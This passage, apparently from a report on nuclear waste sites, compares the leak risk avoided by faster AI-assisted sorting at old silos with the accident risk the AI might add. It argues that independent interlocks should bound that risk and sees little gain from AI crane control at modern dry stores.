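Faster work matters most at old silos and ponds. Take the earlier example of a silo with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in any year, and suppose that workers need 20 years to empty it. The total chance of a leak is about 2 percent. If AI sorting reduced the time to 15 years, the chance would fall to about 1.5 percent. The AI would cancel out this benefit only if it added a yearly chance of an equally serious accident of more than:

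0.005 ÷ 15 = about 1 in 3,000

Nobody can calculate the AI's failure rate well enough to compare it with that figure, but engineers can estimate how often a wired interlock or a radiation detector would fail to stop the harm. If those protections alone keep the added risk well below 1 in 3,000, the site can justify using the AI even if it makes frequent mistakes. The site can't yet justify using the AI for work that is safe only if the AI is right.

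The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up the work. Sorting might be quicker, but people may spend the time saved rechecking items and testing updates. A trial should measure the whole job, from opening the silo to closing the waste container, and count how often someone has to go in to recover the machine.

At a modern dry store, however, the owner would gain little by letting AI control a crane. The casks need little attention, workers receive small doses, and faster robots would not make the store safer. AI could still help examine inspection pictures.
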